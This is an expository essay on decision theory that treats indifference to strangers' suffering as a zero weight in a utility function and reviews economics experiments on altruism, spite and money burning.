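# Indifference to others' suffering as a zero weight in a utility function, and how extreme choices test it

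## What a utility function says about other people's suffering

A person is indifferent to the suffering of others if it never leads them to prefer one outcome to another. Decision theorists and economists can express this with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes a person prefers. The function can include a weight on other people's suffering. Someone with a positive weight will give something up to spare others pain, someone with a negative weight will give something up so that others suffer, and someone who is indifferent has a weight of zero.

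Suppose a woman named Vera says that strangers' pain doesn't matter to her. She means that it never changes what she would choose, not that she enjoys it. Her claim covers a great many choices, most of which she will never face. Checking it requires knowing what a utility function is and where strangers' pain would appear in one.

### From choices to numbers

Vera prefers option A to option B, written A ≻ B, if she would pick A over B. She is indifferent between them, written A ∼ B, if she ranks them exactly equal, so that adding one cent to either option would make her prefer it. A utility function U represents her preferences if U(A) > U(B) exactly when she prefers A to B, and U(A) = U(B) exactly when she is indifferent. For a finite list of outcomes, such a function exists as long as she can compare any two of them and never ranks them in a circle.

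The numbers summarise Vera's choices and do not cause them. A has the higher number because she would take it. A utility function therefore doesn't measure pleasure, and it can describe a person who acts on principle as well as one who acts on appetite.

So far the numbers only rank the outcomes, so 3, 2 and 1 would serve as well as 100, 7 and 1. Measuring how far apart the outcomes are requires lotteries. Suppose Vera can have €80 for certain, or a ticket from a lottery of 100 tickets in which some pay €100 and the rest pay nothing. The textbook chapter *Utilities* describes changing the number of winning tickets until she has no preference between the two options. If that happens at 80 winning tickets, €80 lies four fifths of the way from nothing to €100 on her utility scale. If she needs about 89, the last €20 matters less to her, euro for euro, than the first €80. Someone whose utility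 is the square root of their money, the chapter's example, would need about 89.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the general result in the 1940s. It requires that a person can rank all lotteries without going in circles, that no outcome is so good or so bad that a change in the odds could never offset it, and that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one never reverses their order. Such a person has a utility function whose probability-weighted average ranks every lottery as they do. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

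### The formula and its symbols

A short function is enough to hold Vera's claim:

U = m − w·h(s)

The variable m is the money Vera gains, in euros, and s is the number of hours of severe pain that unknown strangers suffer. The function h converts those hours into the amount of harm used in her valuation. It is zero when nobody suffers, rises with s, and equals 1 at one hour, so one unit of harm is the harm of one hour of severe pain. In the simplest case, h(s) = s, and ten hours count ten times as much as one, but h could also rise ever faster or level off. The weight w is how many euros she would give up to avoid one unit of harm. If h(s) = s, w is a price in euros per hour of severe pain.

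If w is above zero, Vera is averse to suffering, meaning that she prefers strangers to suffer less, other things equal. If w is zero, the second term drops out, so U equals m and she is indifferent to their suffering. If w is below zero, the two minus signs cancel and their suffering adds to her utility, so her preference is malicious rather than indifferent.

Suppose that under option A she gets €100 and strangers suffer ten hours of severe pain, while under option B she gets €80 and nobody suffers. With h(s) = s, the formula gives the following.

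| w (euros per hour) | Attitude to suffering | U of A | U of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Aversion | 50 | 80 | B |
| 1 | Aversion | 90 | 80 | A |
| 0 | Indifference | 100 | 80 | A |
| −1 | Preference | 110 | 80 | A |

Three of these four people take the €100, but only one of the three is indifferent to suffering. Choosing A shows only that w is at most €2 per hour, because the two options tie when w equals €20 divided by ten hours. Two senses of "indifferent" are easy to confuse here. If Vera's w were exactly €2 per hour, she would be indifferent between A and B but not indifferent to suffering.

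Writing money and suffering as separate terms in Vera's utility function is an extra assumption, since a utility function need not have that form. It means that an extra euro is worth the same to her whether strangers suffer for one hour or a thousand, and that an hour of their pain matters equally to her whether she has gained €10 or €10,000. The assumption fails for someone who minds strangers' pain only when she profits from it. Her utility function needs a term that multiplies m and s, and no single w fits her because the weight she gives an hour of pain grows with her gain.

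The formula also values every euro equally, which is reasonable around €100 but doubtful around a million. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, kept his model of laboratory games linear in money because the sums were trivial, and warned that it would be unsuitable for large stakes. For large sums, one can replace m with a function v(m) that rises more and more slowly. This changes the size of any positive weight that a tester would infer from Vera's answers, but it doesn't affect her own claim, because if w is zero, U becomes v(m), which still doesn't depend on the strangers' pain.

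### Edgeworth's sympathy and Ledyard's parameter

Economists have modelled concern for other people as a weight on their utility since at least 1881, when Edgeworth published *Mathematical Psychics*. He considered two people bargaining over a contract. A purely economic agent maximises their own utility, P. Edgeworth supposed that an agent with some sympathy for the other party would, in "a calm, effective moment", maximise P + λΠ, where Π is the other party's utility and λ is a coefficient of effective sympathy. As the two bargainers' coefficients grow, the range of settlements they might reach narrows towards the one with the greatest total utility.

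In an appendix, Edgeworth placed most people between pure egoism, where a neighbour's happiness counts for nothing, and pure utilitarianism, where it counts as much as one's own. They give it a fraction of the weight they give their own, and the fraction shrinks with social distance. Vera may therefore give her sister's pain a lot of weight and a stranger's none. Her claim concerns only strangers, so s counts only their hours.

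More than a century later, a similar term appeared in experimental economics. Ledyard's survey *Public Goods* (1993) begins with a simple experiment. Four students receive $5 each and may put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four. Each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the contributor and gives the other three students $1.50 in total. A student who cares only about their own money contributes nothing, but groups generally contribute between $8 and $12 of the possible $20.

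Ledyard considered several explanations, including a linear one in which each subject maximises their own payment plus β times the total paid to everybody, themselves included. In the four-student game, such a person contributes once β reaches one half, because contributing a dollar costs them 50 cents and raises the group's total by a dollar. If β multiplies only the other people's money, the threshold becomes one third, because the contributor loses 50 cents and the others gain $1.50. Later authors prefer this second version. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, write it as a player's own payoff plus α times the sum of the others' payoffs, and credit it to Ledyard. Levine called a player altruistic if the parameter is above zero, selfish if it is zero, and spiteful if it is below zero.

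Edgeworth's λ and the economists' α multiply other people's welfare or money, whereas w multiplies their pain, so the plus sign in those formulas becomes a minus sign in Vera's. If an hour of severe pain is as bad for a stranger as losing €300, and Vera weighs a stranger's loss at one hundredth of her own, then w is €3 per hour. If she weighs it at zero, w is zero however bad the pain is. Writing the formula in hours also avoids having to compare one person's utility with another's. Lotteries can put one person's preferences on a scale, but *Utilities* explains that they give no way to compare that scale with someone else's. Edgeworth needed such a comparison and had to postulate it. The weight w only compares euros with hours of pain within Vera's own preferences.

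The evidence that formulas of this kind describe real people is mixed. Ledyard doubted that contributions to the pot show altruism. In an experiment by Saijo and Yamaguchi, subjects with a rough payoff table contributed only about half of their tokens even when contributing was more profitable for them. Anyone who interprets contributions as generosity has to interpret this withholding as spite, and Ledyard thought mistakes and inattention were more likely explanations than either.

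Levine ran into a different problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. The rejections imply a certain amount of spite in the population, but proposers drawn from a population that spiteful should demand more than they actually do. Levine got a better fit by letting each player's weight depend on how altruistic they believe the opponent to be. Vera knows nothing about the strangers and they have done nothing to her, so she has no particular grounds for adjusting her weight this way.

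Capraro and colleagues review an experiment by John List in which one player had $10, another had $5, and the first could give the second up to $5. About 70% gave something. List then added the option of taking $1 from the other player. Only 20% took it, but giving nothing became the most common choice. Some people seem to have preferred giving to keeping in the first version and keeping to giving in the second, although the payoffs from those two acts were the same in both. No function of payoffs alone can reproduce that reversal. U = m − w·h(s) also depends only on outcomes, so a weight estimated from one set of options may fail on another.

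### Feeling and weight

The weight w measures what Vera would give up, and none of these coefficients measures an emotion. She might wince at a report of a famine and still take the €100 every time. Another person might feel nothing about strangers and still send them money every month because they think it right. Judging by their choices, the donor puts a positive weight on strangers' suffering, while Vera may put none.

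Amartya Sen's essay "Rational Fools" (1977) is the classic treatment of this difference. Sen wrote that you feel sympathy if knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, and that you have commitment if the knowledge leaves you no worse off but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it. Peacock's *Sympathy* divides Sen's sympathy further into a contemplative kind, which is a feeling, and an active kind, which motivates action. Contemplative sympathy alone leaves w at zero, while commitment can raise it above zero without any feeling.

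Feelings can also lead people to choose as if they put a positive weight on others' suffering. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) points out that some people act unselfishly to lift their own bad mood, which is unselfish in terms of money but arguably selfish once their mood is counted. If Vera gave up €20 to get rid of an unpleasant thought, she would make the same choice as someone who values preventing an hour of a stranger's pain at €2 or more. But a distraction would have served her just as well as relieving the strangers, whereas the weight in the formula applies to their suffering whether or not she ever hears of it.

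Edgeworth thought that a deliberate choice was the right evidence. His test of whether someone is really a utilitarian was whether they would, in a cool moment and with the alternatives in view, sacrifice their own greatest happiness to that of others. Vera's claim calls for a similar test with the opposite expected answer. The tester first has to state the claim precisely enough that some choice would contradict it, as w = 0 and not merely a small w. The tester then has to find choices that people with a zero weight would make differently from people with any other weight. The last step is to ask whether something else, such as a distaste for the money or a misunderstanding of the question, could explain her answers.

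## Why indifference is a zero weight and not a zero utility

Vera's claim that she is indifferent to strangers' pain should be written as a zero weight, w = 0, rather than a zero utility, because the zero point on a utility scale is arbitrary. A person who hates strangers' pain and a person who enjoys it can both give it a utility of zero without changing any of their choices. A weight of zero stays at zero however anyone redraws the scale.

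### Moving the zero and changing the unit

Replacing a utility function U with U′ = aU + b, where a is positive and b is any number, is called a positive affine transformation, and it preserves every preference. If A scores d more than B under U, it scores a·d more under U′, because b cancels. Since a is positive, A still ranks higher. Lotteries keep their order too. A lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise has an expected utility of pU(A) + (1 − p)U(B) under U. Its expected utility under U′ is a times that amount plus b, because the probabilities add up to one. If a were negative, every preference would reverse, and if a were zero, every preference would vanish.

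Temperature scales also have an arbitrary zero. Luce and Suppes point out in *Representational Measurement Theory* that the procedure for measuring temperature determines neither a unit nor an origin. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number means that heat is absent. They contrast this with age, which can be measured in years or months but has a real zero at birth, so someone twice as old as another person in years is also twice as old in months. Utility resembles temperature, so a utility of zero doesn't make an outcome neutral or worthless, and a negative utility doesn't make it bad.

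A ratio of two utility differences has a meaning. The forum post *Pinpointing Utility* illustrates this with a wizard who turns you into a whale for a day. A score of "10.3 awesomes" for that day has no meaning on its own. But you can calculate how much better the whale day is than a normal day, and divide that by how much better a normal day is with a tasty sandwich. If the answer is 500, you would be indifferent between a certain sandwich and a 1-in-500 chance of the whale day. Changing every utility u to au + b leaves this ratio the same, because b cancels within each difference and a cancels in the division.

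### Four outcomes and three people

Suppose that Vera gets either €0 or €10, and that a stranger suffers either no pain or one hour of severe pain. The table compares her with an averse person whose w is €1 per hour and a malicious person whose w is −€1 per hour. The first three columns of numbers follow from U = m − w·h(s). The last two are the averse person's scores plus 1 and the malicious person's scores minus 1.

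| Outcome | Indifferent | Averse | Malicious | Averse, shifted | Malicious, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0, no pain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| €0, pain | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| €10, no pain | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| €10, pain | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

After the shift, the outcome with pain and no money scores 0 for all three people, and the outcome with pain and €10 scores 10. Anyone who looked only at the outcomes with pain would think the three had identical preferences.

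Their choices still differ. If the money is €0 either way, the averse person picks the outcome without pain (1 against 0), the malicious person picks the one with pain (0 against −1), and Vera ranks the two equally. Their choices are the same if the money is €10 either way. The unshifted columns also give these choices.

Shifting the scores can also make Vera seem horrified by the stranger's pain when she is indifferent to it. Subtracting 1,000 from each of her scores gives −1,000 to the outcome with pain and no money. But the outcome with neither pain nor money also gets −1,000, so she still ranks the two equally.

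The score without pain minus the score with pain, divided by what €10 adds to the score, is one tenth for the averse person, zero for Vera and minus one tenth for the malicious person. Shifting the columns doesn't change these ratios, and multiplying them by €10 gives the weights of €1, €0 and −€1 per hour. The averse person's ratio also implies that she would be indifferent between the certain outcome of no pain and no money, and a lottery with one chance in eleven of €10 without pain and ten chances in eleven of pain without money. The lottery averages 10/11 − 10/11 = 0 in the original column and 11/11 + 0 = 1 in the shifted column, which equals the score of the certain outcome in each case.

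### A definition in terms of choices

Vera gives strangers' suffering zero weight if any two outcomes that differ only in that suffering are equally good to her. In symbols, (m, s) ∼ (m, s′) for every sum of money m and all amounts of suffering s and s′. This definition doesn't use utilities, so changing the utility scale can't affect it.

It also implies the formula. If (m, s) is always exactly as good as (m, 0), then U(m, s) = U(m, 0), so her utility depends only on money. This step doesn't assume that money and suffering are separate terms in her utility.

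The words "every sum of money" are necessary because a person might mind strangers' pain only when she profits from it. Suppose her utility is m − 0.1·m·h(s). Her four scores, in the order of the table, are 0, 0, 10 and 9. She ranks pain and no pain equally when there is no money but prefers no pain when there is €10, so a tester who asked only about the first pair would wrongly call her indifferent. Under U = m − w·h(s), by contrast, a single exact tie between two different amounts of suffering at the same sum of money shows that w is zero, because h rises with s.

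In measurement theory, an attribute is inessential if changing it alone always leaves the agent indifferent, and essential otherwise. Strangers' suffering is an inessential attribute for Vera. *Additive Representations on Rank-Ordered Sets. I. The Algebraic Approach* (Wakker, 1991) defines the terms this way. It builds on Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky's *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), a standard work on how to represent preferences over options with several attributes, such as the price, size and location of a flat.

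The usual representation in this field scores each attribute with its own function and adds the scores. Vera's would be v₁(m) + v₂(s), and suffering is inessential exactly when v₂ has the same value at every s. That value need not be zero. Wakker notes that one may add a different constant to each function, as long as any rescaling multiplies them all by the same positive factor, so v₂ could equal 7 whatever happens to the strangers. Zero is the most convenient constant. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) keeps one term and sets the other to zero for a person whose preferences depend only on their own interest.

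In another, equally valid representation, indifference is a one. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, by Bouyssou and Pirlot, explains that when options involve no risk, any increasing function of U represents the same choices as U. Taking the exponential turns the sum into a product. Vera's formula becomes e^m multiplied by e^(−w·h(s)), and if w is zero, the second factor is 1 at every s. The constant varies between representations (0, 7 or 1), but in each of them changing s has no effect on Vera's utility.

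A tester also can't measure h when an attribute is inessential. For someone with a positive weight, the tester can measure h with a standard sequence, much like marking a ruler by laying copies of a short rod end to end. With the averse person and a fixed step of €1, the tester finds how many hours of pain would cancel an extra euro, then how many further hours would cancel another, and so on. Each step adds the same amount of harm. If the marks fall at one, two and three hours, h is proportional to s, and if they get closer together as the hours increase, h rises faster and faster. With Vera, the tester can't make the first mark, since no number of hours cancels a euro. She might believe that the tenth hour of torture is far worse than the first, but her choices would be the same if she believed the opposite.

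### Which comparisons of weights mean something

Rescaling Vera's formula as U′ = aU + b, with a > 0, gives a·m − a·w·h(s) + b, so the coefficient on suffering changes from w to a·w. With a = 100, the averse person's coefficient rises from 1 to 100, although she cares no more than before. The ratio of that coefficient to the one on money is still w, the price in euros. The number for that price depends on the units of money and time, so €3 per hour is also 300 cents per hour or 5 cents per minute. But €0 per hour is zero in any currency and any unit of time, and no positive factor can make a positive weight negative.

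The size of a weight is harder to interpret when the weight applies to another person's utility, because each person's utility has its own arbitrary unit. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, considers voters who each maximise a weighted sum of how well various people do by those people's own standards. He calls it meaningless to say that a voter puts a higher weight on one person's utility than on another's, unless something has fixed the scales of those two utilities. But he allows comparisons of ratios, such as saying that one voter's weight on Jack relative to Kay is higher than another voter's.

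Suppose the first voter gives Jack's utility a weight of 2 and Kay's a weight of 1, and the second gives them 3 and 1. If we multiply all of Jack's utilities by four, we must divide both voters' weights on him by four, to 0.5 and 0.75, to keep their preferences the same. The first voter's weight on Jack was twice the weight on Kay and is now half of it, though no preference has changed. But the second voter's ratio of Jack's weight to Kay's is still 1.5 times the first voter's.

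The same rescaling leaves a weight of zero unchanged, because a quarter of zero is zero, and turns a weight of −2 into −0.5, which is still negative. So Mori's objection applies to claims that one weight is larger than another, but not to claims that a weight is zero, positive or negative. Mori doesn't draw this conclusion, because he assumes that every voter puts a positive weight on every person. He concedes that this assumption is strong and adds that the weights could be quite small.

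His method of comparing weights depends on that assumption. In one of his examples, Jack could attend a school closer to home and Kay could attend a school with a programme she wants. A voter considers a gamble in which either both children get their wish or neither does, and states the probability of both getting it that would make the gamble as good as Jack alone getting his wish for certain. The voter then does the same for Kay. If the answers are two thirds and one third, Jack's wish counts twice as much as Kay's. A voter who cares about neither child is indifferent at every probability, so the method yields no ratio.

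Mori's proposed rule for society, which takes the geometric mean of the voters' weights, also shows the gap between zero and a very small weight. If nine of ten voters give Jack a weight of 1 and the tenth gives him 0.001, society's weight on Jack is about 0.5. If we extended the rule to a tenth voter who gives him zero, the product of the ten weights would be zero, and so would society's weight on Jack, whatever weights the other nine gave him.

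Measuring weights in euros per hour avoids part of the difficulty, because an hour is the same length for everyone. If Vera would pay €50 to spare her sister an hour of severe pain and nothing to spare a stranger the same hour, the two prices are comparable. They don't show how much more she cares about her sister per unit of welfare, since an hour of pain may be worse for one person than for the other. But if she would pay nothing, her weight on the stranger's pain is zero however bad the hour is for the stranger.

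### Any gain against any amount of suffering

If others' pain has zero weight in Vera's utility function, she takes any gain, however small, no matter how much pain comes with it. Let g be any gain above zero and s any number of hours of strangers' pain. Taking the gain gives her m + g, which is more than the m she gets by refusing, so she takes it. Because s doesn't appear in the comparison, she accepts one cent with a million hours of pain just as she accepts €100 with ten. She also prefers a one-in-a-million chance of one cent to nothing, even if a million hours of strangers' pain come with it.

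A positive weight, however small, behaves differently when h(s) = s. A person whose w is a tenth of a cent per hour accepts one cent in return for nine hours of strangers' pain and refuses it for eleven. She has a limit for every sum, and Vera has none. (If h levels off, someone with a positive weight may also accept any amount of suffering in return for a large enough gain, but not in return for every gain.)

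Vera will take one cent to spare strangers a million hours of pain as readily as she will take it to let them suffer. Someone who accepted the cent only when it came with suffering would have a weight below zero. Indifference is equivalent to accepting any gain, however small, in both cases. If every gain is enough to make her accept an amount of suffering h(s), then w·h(s), her weight on suffering times that amount, is smaller than every positive number. If every gain is also enough to make her prevent that suffering, then w·h(s) is larger than every negative number, so it must be zero.

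Vera would therefore pay nothing to find out what happens to the strangers if the information has no bearing on her money, because no answer could change her choice.

### Weights that depend on who suffers

So far s has been a total, as though it made no difference which strangers the hours belonged to. A more general formula gives each person their own weight:

U = m − w₁·h(s₁) − w₂·h(s₂) − …

Here s₁ is the first stranger's hours of pain, w₁ is the weight on them, and so on.

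Weights of this kind can average zero even when none of them is zero. Suppose a man would pay €2 to spare a compatriot an hour of severe pain and €2 to make a foreigner suffer for an hour. A tester asks him about a stranger who is equally likely to be either. Each hour of the stranger's pain is equally likely to be worth −€2 or €2 to him, so with h(s) = s it averages zero. He will say that he doesn't care whether the stranger suffers for one hour or a thousand, although he isn't indifferent to suffering. If somebody must suffer ten hours of pain, he would pay up to €40 for it to be a foreigner instead of a compatriot, because sparing the compatriot is worth €20 to him and making the foreigner suffer is worth another €20.

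*Utilities* describes the same mistake in a decision about a hand cream. The cream raises toxicity in the half of the population with one gene and lowers it in the half with another, so the average effect is zero and a regulator might approve it. Counting toxicity separately for each group would reveal the harm to the first. The chapter treats this as a general difficulty because nothing determines the correct way to divide an outcome into attributes.

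We can resolve this difficulty for Vera's claim by considering her weight on each stranger separately. If each of these weights is zero, her weight on any group of strangers is also zero. A zero weight on a group does not imply a zero weight on each member, as the example of the man with the foreigners shows. The definition of indifference in terms of choices already requires considering each stranger separately, because two outcomes with the same total suffering but different victims differ only in others' suffering, so she must rank them equally.

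Partial concern is harder to detect than concern that cancels out. If Vera gave no weight to 999 strangers out of 1,000 and €2 per hour to the remaining one, her average weight would be €0.002 per hour, the same as that of someone with a faint concern for everybody. Such differences between victims are likely in practice. Mori warns that people may give lower weights to others because of their race, gender or class, and that a society which relies on those weights inherits the prejudice. If a tester describes the victims only as "strangers", Vera's answers apply to whomever she imagines.

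### Concern that is only instrumental

Vera may also have reasons to prevent strangers' pain other than concern for them. In the earlier choice between €100 with ten hours of pain and €80 with none, the strangers might work in a factory that supplies her shop, and their ten hours of pain might cost her €30 in late deliveries. The first option would then leave her with €70, so she would take the €80 even though her w is still zero. A tester who didn't know about the factory would conclude that she values sparing a stranger an hour of pain at €2 or more.

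Her finances could also make her look malicious. If she sold painkillers and earned €3 for each hour that strangers suffered, she would prefer them to suffer more, even though her weight on their suffering is still zero. In general, an extra hour of pain changes her utility by the change in her money minus w times the change in harm, and her ordinary behaviour shows only the combined effect. To isolate w, m has to include every effect of the strangers' suffering on her income. The phrase "alike in everything except that suffering" in the definition serves the same purpose, and it also covers effects on her health and safety.

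Sometimes no two outcomes available to her fit the definition. Suppose the painkiller business is her only income and always brings in €3 per hour of pain. With h(s) = s, every possible outcome has the form (3s, s), and its utility is 3s − w·s, or (3 − w)·s. For any w below €3 per hour, she prefers more pain to less, and changing w within that range only multiplies all her utilities by a positive number. An averse Vera with a w of €2 per hour, an indifferent Vera and a malicious Vera would therefore make the same choices, including choices between lotteries.

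Mori finds this problem in the allocation of three houses among three people. One of them has a utility of 2 if she gets house A, 1 for B and 0 for C. She may want A for herself and not care where the others live. But she would have the same utilities if she liked C best for herself (worth 2 to her, against 1 for B and 0 for A) and cared a good deal about which houses the others get. Her own house can't change unless somebody else's does, so we can't tell from her preferences which description is true. A fourth house removes the ambiguity, because she can then move into the empty one while the others stay where they are.

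A tester could do much the same for Vera by guaranteeing her €30 whatever happens to her sales, so that the strangers' pain can vary while her income stays fixed. If her concern about their pain is purely instrumental, she should then rank every amount of it equally.

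## Preferring that others suffer: why zero cannot represent it

A person who prefers that strangers suffer has a negative weight on their suffering. Suppose someone gets the same sum of money m either way and prefers the outcome with more suffering, s′, to the outcome with less, s. In the formula,

m − w·h(s′) > m − w·h(s)

The money cancels, which leaves w·(h(s′) − h(s)) < 0. The term in brackets is positive because h rises with suffering, so w must be negative. If w were zero, the formula would describe someone who ranks the two outcomes equally. Adding a constant to every utility score doesn't change which outcome the person prefers.

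### What a euro spent on harm shows

Suppose Otto pays €1 so that a stranger suffers an hour of severe pain, and he gains nothing else from the pain. If he kept the euro, his utility would be m. An hour of severe pain is one unit of harm, so paying gives him m − 1 − w. He pays, so m − 1 − w is at least m, and w is −1 or lower. If €2 is the most he would pay for the hour, w is −2 and his utility function is U = m + 2·h(s).

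Offering Otto money to harm the stranger would reveal much less. Vera accepts €1 to let a stranger suffer for an hour because she accepts any gain. Otto accepts because he values both the euro and the stranger's suffering. In general, if someone accepts a sum g along with an amount of suffering s, their w is at most g/h(s). If g is positive, that limit is above zero, so Otto, Vera and people with a faint aversion to suffering all accept. A larger offer only raises the limit, so that people with a stronger aversion accept too.

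The limit drops below zero only if the chooser gives something up to cause the harm. The table uses an assumed w of −2 for Otto and adds an averse person whose w is €0.50 per hour.

| Effect on the chooser of letting a stranger suffer for an hour | What accepting shows | Averse person | Vera | Otto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains €1 | w is at most 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| No effect | w is at most 0 | Refuses | Either | Accepts |
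| Loses €1 | w is at most −1 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

The cost can also be a gain that the chooser turns down. If a tester offers €0.50 to anyone who will spare the stranger an hour of pain, Vera takes the money and Otto refuses it, because the stranger's hour of pain is worth €2 to him.

Someone who refuses to pay for harm may still wish to harm. A person whose w is −€0.20 per hour keeps their euro, although they would choose the pain if it were free. To find such people, a tester has to set a small but nonzero price for the harm, such as a cent an hour.

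The payment also has to be a sacrifice for Otto. In *Empathy in Bimatrix Games*, Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine (2017) give other people's payoffs a positive, zero or negative weight, as Levine did, but also allow a negative weight on the player's own payoff. Such a player would give up a euro even if it bought nothing. The tester can rule this out by checking that Otto won't pay €1 for nothing.

### Sadism, spite and revenge

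Even a real sacrifice can be interpreted in several ways. Otto may want the stranger to suffer, or he may want to be better off than the stranger and see the stranger's pain as a way to achieve that. He may also be retaliating for an injury. Only a preference for the suffering itself makes w negative, which is why Vera's painkiller sales didn't make her malicious.

Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, separate these motives in a utility function for people who can destroy one another's money. It starts with the player's own money and adds four terms:

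- a value for how the two players' payoffs compare
- a fixed bonus, α, for the act of destroying
- a bonus, β, for every unit of damage
- a bonus for retaliating against harm that the other player has done or seems likely to do

Of these terms, β is the closest to a negative w, because it multiplies the amount of harm. If we measured damage in suffering instead of money, w would equal −β.

The difference between α and β affects what we can conclude from Otto's paying €1. If giving the order is worth €1.20 to him whatever follows, he will pay €1 for an hour of pain and also €1 for a minute of it, and his w could be zero. To find out, the tester can make one hour of pain certain and ask what he would pay for a second hour. With a w of −2 and h(s) = s, he would pay up to €2. If he enjoys only giving the order, and has already given it, he would pay nothing.

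We can tell the other motives apart by changing the harm and the victim. The next table assumes that each person has a single motive, the price is low, and the spiteful person compares only amounts of money.

| What the payment buys | Sadist | Spiteful person | Avenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of pain for an innocent stranger | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| A painless loss of €50 for an innocent stranger | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
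| A painless loss of €50 for someone who robbed the chooser | Refuses | Pays | Pays |

If the spiteful person also counts pain as a setback, they may pay in the first row too. The tester could then add €1,000 in compensation, enough to leave the stranger better off overall. The sadist would still pay for the pain, but the spiteful person would now pay to prevent the pain and compensation together.

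### Paying to burn other people's money

Economists have mostly studied the destruction of money. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, ran an experiment with 116 people in groups of four, mainly at Warwick University. The participants first built up money by betting. The two people in each group whose surnames came first in the alphabet received larger stakes and a gift, and finished this stage with about £11 on average, while the other two had about £6. Everyone could then anonymously destroy, or "burn", other people's money by giving up some of their own. Burning £1 cost 2p, 5p, 10p or 25p, depending on the session, and nobody could gain by it.

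At Warwick, 62.5% of the participants burned money, and the average participant lost nearly half of their earnings this way. The price of burning had no clear effect on whether people burned, and the amount they burned fell noticeably only at 25p. Zizzo and Oswald had expected the highest price to stop burning almost completely.

If these people had a fixed negative weight on other people's money, the price of burning it should have mattered. Someone who gives another person's pound a weight of −0.10 will burn it for 5p but not for 25p, so fewer people should burn money at higher prices unless nearly all of the burners have weights below −0.25. A fixed weight also treats rich and poor victims alike, but most burners took at least as much from the richest player as from the next richest. Participants who had received no gift preferred to burn other people's gifts over other people's betting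 winnings. Zizzo and Oswald concluded that these participants cared whether people deserved their money. They thought that the favoured participants, who didn't make this distinction, expected others to burn their money and were retaliating in advance.

Burning may also have been free for some participants. The experimenters raised any negative final balance to zero, so a participant who expected to end below zero would lose nothing by burning. About 30% of the burners did go bankrupt in this way. But in the Warwick sessions bankruptcy was about as common among those who burned nothing (27.5%) as among the burners (26.3%), and bankrupt burners burned only slightly more than the others. Zizzo and Oswald therefore doubted that the rule had distorted their results.

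Jeon and Mago describe a later experiment in which Zizzo let only one side burn money. People burned less when nobody could burn their money in return, and they paid more attention to the price. They still burned money in ways that reduced inequality.

### The joy-of-destruction game

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove inequality as a motive by pairing students who had the same expected earnings. The 40 students at Tilburg University earned money over several rounds by evaluating magazine advertisements. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's money, in steps of 10 cents. In the open version, students knew exactly what their partner had done. In the hidden version, a random draw also destroyed some of their money, so they usually couldn't tell whether their partner was responsible.

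The students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden version. Students with low earnings were no more destructive than the rest, which counts against envy as the motive. Abbink and Sadrieh attributed the destruction to pleasure in being nasty, though they acknowledged that some students might have been retaliating in advance.

But destroying money cost the students nothing, so indifference could explain the results too. An indifferent student who picked one of the nine possible amounts at random would destroy something eight times out of nine, and half of the maximum on average. If 42% of the students did this and the rest never destroyed anything, students would destroy money in about 37% of decisions, and the average loss would be 21% of the maximum. The actual figures in the hidden version were 39.4% and 20.4%. The low rate in the open version is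 also consistent with indifference, because a student who doesn't care about their partner's money still has a reason to avoid retaliation. This doesn't show that the students chose at random, but it does show that a choice that costs nothing can't distinguish Otto from Vera.

*The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) reports a single-round version of the game in which players start with equal amounts and pay to destroy their partner's money. Jeon and Mago, who attribute this version to Abbink and Herrmann, put the price at one fifth of the damage. They report that 25.8% of the participants destroyed money when a random draw could hide what they had done, and 10% when it couldn't. Indifference doesn't explain this, since an indifferent person wouldn't have paid to destroy. Fear might, because 56.3% of the destroyers in the hidden version, and 85.7% of those in the open version, expected their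 partner to destroy their money.

If fear is the explanation, destruction should stop when only one player can destroy. The experiments that Jeon and Mago review have mixed results. Abbink and de Haan let players pay to wipe out a partner's accumulated earnings. When both players could do so, 77.8% did, and when only one could, nobody did. In a similar game by Simunovic and colleagues, about half of the players struck first when both could strike, compared with 4% when only one could. But Kessler and colleagues found that 15.5% of players destroyed when only they could, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that 11% did.

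Jeon and Mago take the last two figures as a sign that some people destroy out of pure malice. But Chowdhury and colleagues made destruction free, so their 11% could include indifferent people who pressed the button out of curiosity. Abbink and de Haan's result is more informative because their players had to pay to destroy, and it shows no sign of a negative weight. Their price may still have been too high to reveal a small one.

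A field experiment by Prediger and colleagues with herders in southern Namibia, which Jeon and Mago also review, provides better evidence for negative weights. Of the herders, 32% paid to reduce another participant's income. Among those who did not expect the other person to do the same to them, 22% still paid in areas with poor grazing and 7% in areas with better grazing. Neither indifference nor fear explains why they paid. They might have wanted to end up with more money than the other herder, though, and a herder who loses income in an experiment isn't in pain.

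Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies, with 24,086 participants, on destroying income with no prospect of financial gain. People destroyed money in about 30% of cases. The rate ranged from 14% in games where players could punish one another for failing to cooperate to 60% in vendetta games, where players take turns to steal from each other at a cost and revenge is an obvious motive. In the experiments on money burning and joy of destruction, people destroyed less often when it cost them something. Negative weights of different sizes would produce this pattern, because each rise in the price would deter the people whose weights are closest to zero. The same pattern would appear if some of those who destroy for free are indifferent.

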